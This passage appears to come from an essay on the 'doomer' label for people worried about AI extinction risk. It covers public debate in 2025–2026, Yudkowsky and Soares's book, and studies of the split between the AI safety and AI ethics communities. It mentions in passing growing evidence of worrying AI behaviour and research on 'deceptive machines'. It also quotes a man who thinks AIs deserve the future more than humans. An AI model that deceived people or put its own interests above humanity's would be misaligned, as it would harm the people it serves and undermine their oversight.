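Researchers no longer avoid mentioning extinction. At NeurIPS 2025, according to Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci complained that people kept discussing "mass unemployment versus human extinction" and said too little about immediate risks such as chatbot addiction. The Future of Life Institute has also become more direct. In 2025 it published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, and more than 134,000 people have signed.

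People worried about AI risk now face a different label, "doomer". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the start of an article for *MIT Technology Review*, notes that many of them would rather be called AI safety advocates. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan said that the idea of imminent general AI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong".

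Russell answered that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". A disappointing product could weaken a forecast of general AI within two or three years, but not the argument that a capable machine with the wrong objective would be dangerous. The disappointment soon faded as AI became much better at research mathematics over the following year.

The word "doomer" refers to what people predict, rather than to the circles they come from, as "singularitarian" does. It applies as easily to Hinton and Bengio, who have never belonged to the rationalist community, as to Yudkowsky. It is also used by people who agree on little else. Sacks and Krishnan wanted AI to develop faster, while a critic of the AI boom interviewed by Salon (2026) was equally dismissive of "doomerism". Hinton nevertheless thought the biggest change of recent years was that "people who are hard to dismiss" were now giving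 the warning, and he named Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as an example.

Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, a report for *The Atlantic*, also wrote that the doomers had become harder to dismiss. Wong's two reasons match the two explanations of the early rejection. Evidence of worrying behaviour in AI systems had grown, and the doomers had learned to present their case better, in long reports with data, appendices and footnotes. Vice President JD Vance said he had read one of these reports, the forecast *AI 2027*.

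The reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, shows how much had changed even for Yudkowsky, the person most closely tied to the old circles. The book became a bestseller in September 2025, and both Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, and the security expert Bruce Schneier recommended it. Two years earlier, Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) had accused "doomsayers" of making a misguided bet on hypothetical dangers and had linked them to longtermism and its rich supporters, naming Musk and Tallinn. Schneier could recommend the book and still think the movement's priorities were wrong. Other readers were scornful, and a month after Wong's article *The Atlantic* published a review headed "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying".

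Critics still bring up the old connections, though they now talk more about effective altruism and money than about immortality. Brownell (2023), in *Doom, Inc*, described the warnings from Hinton and Bengio as the tip of an iceberg, with a "well-funded global movement that wants you to fear AI" beneath it. The TESCREAL thesis dates from the same period. Hinton's reputation had not removed suspicion of the people around the warning, and some critics thought those people had influenced Hinton too.

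Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh report that many observers treat ties to rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism as a defining feature of AI safety. They say this still worries researchers who want to make AI safe but don't share those philosophies, and has made the atmosphere divisive and sometimes unhealthy. They want a broader definition of AI safety so that these researchers don't feel excluded.

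Roytburg and Miller tried to measure one of these divisions. They collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and looked at who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities, and that 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the connections between them. The two groups might rarely work together because studying racial bias in hiring software takes different skills from studying deceptive machines. But Roytburg and Miller also mention a long-running complaint in the ethics community that talk of extinction takes money and attention away from people AI is already harming.

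Newer associations can also embarrass people concerned about AI risk. In a 2026 interview with Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun, who reports on Silicon Valley's AI subcultures, recalled a man who thought superintelligent AIs would deserve the future more than people do. He feared that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. Sun did not think most people at AI companies agreed with him, but said such views made it very hard to make progress on policy or safety.
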